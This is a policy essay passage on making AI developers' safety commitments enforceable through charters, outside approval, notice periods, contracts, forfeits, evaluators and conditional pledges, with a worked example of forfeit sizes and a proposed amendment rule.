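OpenAI shows both the weakness and the strength of this device. A nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone controlled the company, but in 2025 the company proposed to restructure. Goldman (2025) reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, warned in an open letter that this would let OpenAI buy itself out of the nonprofit's control. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce it, according to MLex (2025).

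They approved a restructuring the following month, with conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the board, a safety committee kept the power to halt a release, and directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

These protections depended on officials who could block the deal, and an ordinary company has nobody in that position. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses, generally only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Those shareholders will often profit from the decision they would have to challenge.

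The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, which is meant to make them more independent. But the board only has to consult them before it changes the safety policy. Anthropic could require their approval instead, at least for any change that removes or weakens a safeguard.

Requiring approval won't protect a commitment if the approvers agree too readily. Anthropic's trustees might well have supported ending the pause commitment, because the company's arguments for ending it were serious. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A veto would be more credible if the trustees had their own technical staff and had to publish their reasons when they approved a weaker policy.

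### Notice periods and contracts

Advance notice is much easier to arrange. A developer could promise not to weaken its policy until 90 days after publishing the new text. Employees, customers and regulators could then object while the old policy still applied. Under SB 53, they may not hear of a change until a month after it happens.

A notice period works best against changes that a company makes because a deadline is close. A developer that discovers in May that it cannot meet a standard in time for a model due in June would have to delay the model or openly break its commitment. A determined company can still publish its plan, ignore the objections and wait. The notice period itself also needs protection, or the company can delete it before changing anything else.

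If a developer makes a promise in a contract, the other party can sue if the developer breaks it. For example, a bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep certain safeguards and to refund the bank if it drops them. But the other party can also release the developer from the promise. Most customers want the newest model soon and might trade a safeguard for a discount. A customer can also use its position to press for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did.

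Governments may be better contract partners if they want safety for its own sake, but elections change what they want. The commitment would be harder to withdraw if the contract also gave an independent body the right to enforce the safety clauses, so that no single customer could waive them.

### How large a forfeit would have to be

A developer could also hand over money in advance and agree to forfeit it for breaking a promise. For this to work, the amount must exceed the profit from breaking the promise. This example uses a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic's run rate had reached by April 2026. The other figures are invented.

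Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $3 billion a year, and half of that would be profit. Each week of delay then costs the company about $29 million. Suppose also that if the company releases the model without the promised safeguards, there is a 60% chance that an independent panel will find a breach and the company will lose its money. The forfeit must then be larger than the cost of the delay divided by 0.6.

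| Delay needed to keep the promise | Profit lost through the delay | Smallest forfeit that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $58 million | $96 million |
| 13 weeks | $375 million | $625 million |
| 1 year | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The second row is too low if customers leave during the delay and don't come back. If the company also lost 5% of its existing revenue for three years, at the same profit margin, a 13-week delay would cost it another $2.25 billion. The forfeit would then have to be about $4.4 billion. Damage to the company's reputation from breaking the promise would reduce the forfeit needed, because the company would lose more by breaking it.

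By the same arithmetic, a single SB 53 penalty of $1 million equals the profit from about six hours of sales. Even if a court counted every day as a new violation, the maximum would be $7 million a week, a quarter of what the company would gain. Under the earlier limit of $10 million, daily penalties would have totaled $70 million a week, which would make the breach unprofitable even with a 60% chance of paying. The EU's maximum fine for this company would be $900 million. At the same odds, the expected fine would exceed the profit from avoiding a delay of up to about 19 weeks.

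A fixed sum also deters less as the company grows. If revenue and the profit from the new model both doubled, $625 million would outweigh the profit lost to a delay of only six and a half weeks. A better forfeit would be a share of revenue, in this case about 2.1%, topped up every year.

A company that deposits money as a guarantee of its promise must not be able to get it back by changing the agreement or choosing a friendly judge. An independent agent should hold the money, and a panel whose members the company cannot replace should decide whether it has broken the promise. If it has, the money should not go to a rival, which would have a reason to allege breaches, or to a charity that the company controls. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the harm, so the lawyers drafting the agreement would need to show how they arrived at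 the sum.

No realistic forfeit would restrain a developer that expected to win the whole market by moving first. Forfeits are much better suited to promises that require delays of weeks or months, such as finishing a test before release, than to promises of an open-ended pause.

### Evaluators, and promises that wait for rivals

Outside evaluators make a breach easier to discover, which raises the developer's chance of losing the money. If that chance rose from the example's 60% to 90%, the forfeit needed for a 13-week delay would fall from $625 million to $417 million.

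Evaluators are useful only if they can see the relevant work and talk about it. A developer that chooses its evaluator, pays it and approves its report can end the relationship after a bad finding. A contract could prevent some of this by running for several years, letting the evaluator publish its general conclusions without approval, and letting it tell the public at once if the developer cuts off its access, even if it can't say what it found.

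There may also be too few qualified evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyzed an OpenAI governance plan and found that the plan's audits depend on certified assessors and evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The institute expects these to take several years to develop. Until then, evaluators can check whether a company did what it promised more reliably than they can check whether its model is safe.

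A developer that cannot act alone without falling too far behind its rivals could make a promise that takes effect only when they make the same one. This reverses a competitor clause, since rivals' behaviour would add a duty instead of removing one. However, the promise might never take effect, and the developer would get credit for a duty it never had.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in 1997, worked this way. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including developed countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not meet the emissions requirement without Russia. Russia used this position to bargain, and the treaty took effect only in 2005. An AI promise that needed every leading developer would give each of them the same bargaining power. It would be safer to require, say, four of the five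 largest, name a public body to count them, and set a date after which each company must either accept the duty anyway or publicly withdraw.

Members can also leave after a conditional promise has taken effect, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012. The promise therefore needs a notice period or a forfeit for members that leave.

### Two promises of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

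The table shows how a company could use each device to strengthen the two promises.

| Device | White House Accord | Evaluator pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Put the audit in the company's SB 53 framework, so that skipping it is a violation | Do the same for the evaluator's access |
| Charter | Write the board committee and its powers into the charter | Let trustees or the nonprofit choose the evaluator |
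| Outside approval | Require the auditor's agreement to any narrower audit | Require the trustees' agreement before access ends |
| Notice | Announce a change of auditor 90 days ahead | Announce an end to access 90 days ahead |
| Contract | Let the auditor publish its main findings | Guarantee access for three years, with a right to publish |
| Forfeit | Lose a set sum for every quarter that an audit is late | Lose a set sum if the company shuts the evaluator out |
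| Rivals | Add stricter duties once four of the six companies accept them | Widen access once other developers match it |

The measure in the first row would achieve the most for the least effort. A company covered by SB 53 could make its promise enforceable the same day by adding one sentence to its legal framework. A signatory that declines to do this for a promise it made beside the president probably wants to be able to drop that promise.

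The evaluator pledges have more potential than the accord, because an evaluator inside the company could see changes that never appear in a document. They are also easier to keep in name only. A company could embed one person with no access to the models in training and still keep the pledge as Altman and Amodei announced it. The pledge should at least name the evaluator, set a start date, list the systems the evaluator can see and state its right to publish.

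Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment helps the accord only if someone on the force collects the audits and publishes the names of companies that have not produced one.

Since then, Anthropic has announced a delay to pre-training and moved staff to safety work, but neither step requires giving an outsider any power. OpenAI's record on access is in dispute. Two months after OpenAI made its pledge, Bonta accused the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. A company may reasonably tell an evaluator more than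 it tells an opponent in a lawsuit. But if an embedded evaluator with the right to publish had been there in the summer, they could have reported the number of incidents without an investigation.

### Correcting mistakes without a free exit

The main objection to all these devices is that they could lock in mistakes. Developers make promises before they understand the models those promises will cover. A required test may turn out to measure nothing useful, and staff who must keep running it will have less time for better tests. Anthropic had this problem with its three-month testing interval.

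But a developer can correct a mistake without being able to leave whenever it likes. It could adopt an amendment rule with five parts:

1. A change that strengthens a safeguard takes effect at once.
2. A replacement also takes effect at once if an independent reviewer finds it at least as protective as the old safeguard.
3. Any other change takes effect after 90 days and does not apply to models already in training when the company announces it.
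4. In an emergency, the company may suspend a safeguard for 30 days. It must tell the reviewer immediately, and the safeguard then returns automatically.
5. A company that abandons the promise without following these steps loses its forfeit.

Under this rule, a company can change a commitment quickly only if it has evidence to support the change, and it must wait before making an unpopular one. The third part of the rule matters most because it removes the benefit of weakening a commitment just before a model is ready. The table applies the rule to three of Anthropic's past changes.

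| Change | What would have happened under the rule |
|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | A reviewer could have approved it at once, because Anthropic had evidence that the shorter interval led to worse tests |
| May 2025: a narrower security standard, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 | The old standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4, unless a reviewer accepted the narrower one as equally protective |
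| February 2026: the end of the pause commitment | The change would have waited until 25 May, and the old commitment would have covered models already in training |

Under the rule, Anthropic could still have dropped the pause commitment for later models after waiting three months. But critics would have had those months to make their case, and employees who had relied on the promise could have decided whether to stay before it ended.

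A reviewer can also block a good change or approve a bad one. If it wrongly blocks a change, the company can still make it later through the 90-day route. The rule has no remedy for a wrong approval, so the reviewer should publish its reasons, and the company should not be able to choose a new reviewer for each change.

Notice periods, outside approval and forfeits suit this kind of flexibility because they let a company change its commitments while making the change harder. Amending a charter is too slow a way to correct a technical threshold, but a charter is a good place for the amendment rule itself, because managers could not then delete the rule in order to withdraw a promise. Legislators could do something similar by amending SB 53 so that a weaker framework never applies to a model already in training, which would close the gap in the law without prescribing any developer's safeguards.
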